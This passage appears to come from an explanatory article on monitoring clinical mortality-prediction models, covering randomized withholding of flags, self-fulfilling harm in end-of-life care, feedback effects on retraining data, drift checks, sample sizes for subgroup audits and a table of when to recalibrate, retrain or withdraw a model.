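Randomizing individual patients would be simpler, but a doctor who receives some flags may start to treat other patients differently, as may have happened in Pennsylvania. A hospital unwilling to withhold flags for its sickest patients could withhold them only near the threshold, such as for predicted risks between 10% and 15%. That would show whether borderline flags are useful, but not whether doctors are giving up too early on patients at very high risk.

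Researchers have so far shown that self-fulfilling harm is possible in end-of-life care, but not that it has occurred. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, though they mention that doctors use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, a practice that carries this risk. In the Tennessee trial of default palliative care referral, death rates were similar in the two groups, but the trial used a points score and did not tell doctors to withhold treatment. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because this kind of harm would appear as good accuracy in routine monitoring.

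Feedback also affects the data used to train the next version. If flags lead to care that prevents deaths, the new records will show people with dangerous signs surviving, and a retrained model may learn that those signs are harmless. An illustration from a 2023 study by Vaid and colleagues, published by Newswise, depicts this problem for medical prediction models in general. Withholding flags for a random group of patients would give developers cleaner data for retraining.

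### When to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Each week, staff can check measures such as the share of patients flagged, the average predicted risk and the share of missing inputs. At Pennsylvania, the drop in flags was measurable long before anyone could count the deaths that followed. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* shows one way to decide when a change is large enough to investigate. The researchers compared the accuracy of a blood culture tool with statistical control limits, which mark the range of normal variation, and found that it stayed within them for the full year they tracked it.

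Checking predictions against deaths takes longer. For a six-month model, the results for January's predictions can't be complete before the end of July, and late death records may add weeks or months. A large health system could reasonably review the results every three months, using the latest patients with full follow-up.

Comparing groups requires more data. If a model misses 40% of deaths in a group, an estimate of that rate based on 100 deaths has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and an estimate based on 22 deaths has a margin of about 20. At a death rate of 4%, auditors would need about 2,500 patients to observe 100 deaths, so they may have to combine data from several years or hospitals to study small groups.

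The hospital should decide before launch which findings will lead to action, so that staff who like the model can't explain away bad results later.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An input suddenly disappears or changes | Pause the affected flags and repair the data |
| Risks are too high or too low, but the ranking is still good | Recalibrate |
| The link between inputs and death has changed for good | Retrain, then run silently before showing flags again |
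| The model misses many more deaths in one group | Look for missing data, then test better inputs or a separate threshold |
| Flags do not improve care compared with withheld flags | Withdraw, or change what happens after a flag |
| Flags lead to unwanted loss of treatment or to avoidable deaths | Withdraw at once |

Kolla and colleagues similarly recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. They also suggest that regulators set limits for acceptable drift. A fall in AUC alone does not justify withdrawing a model, because it may mean that flagged patients are living longer.

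Clinicians need to know when a hospital pauses or withdraws a model, so that they don't mistake the absence of flags for good news.
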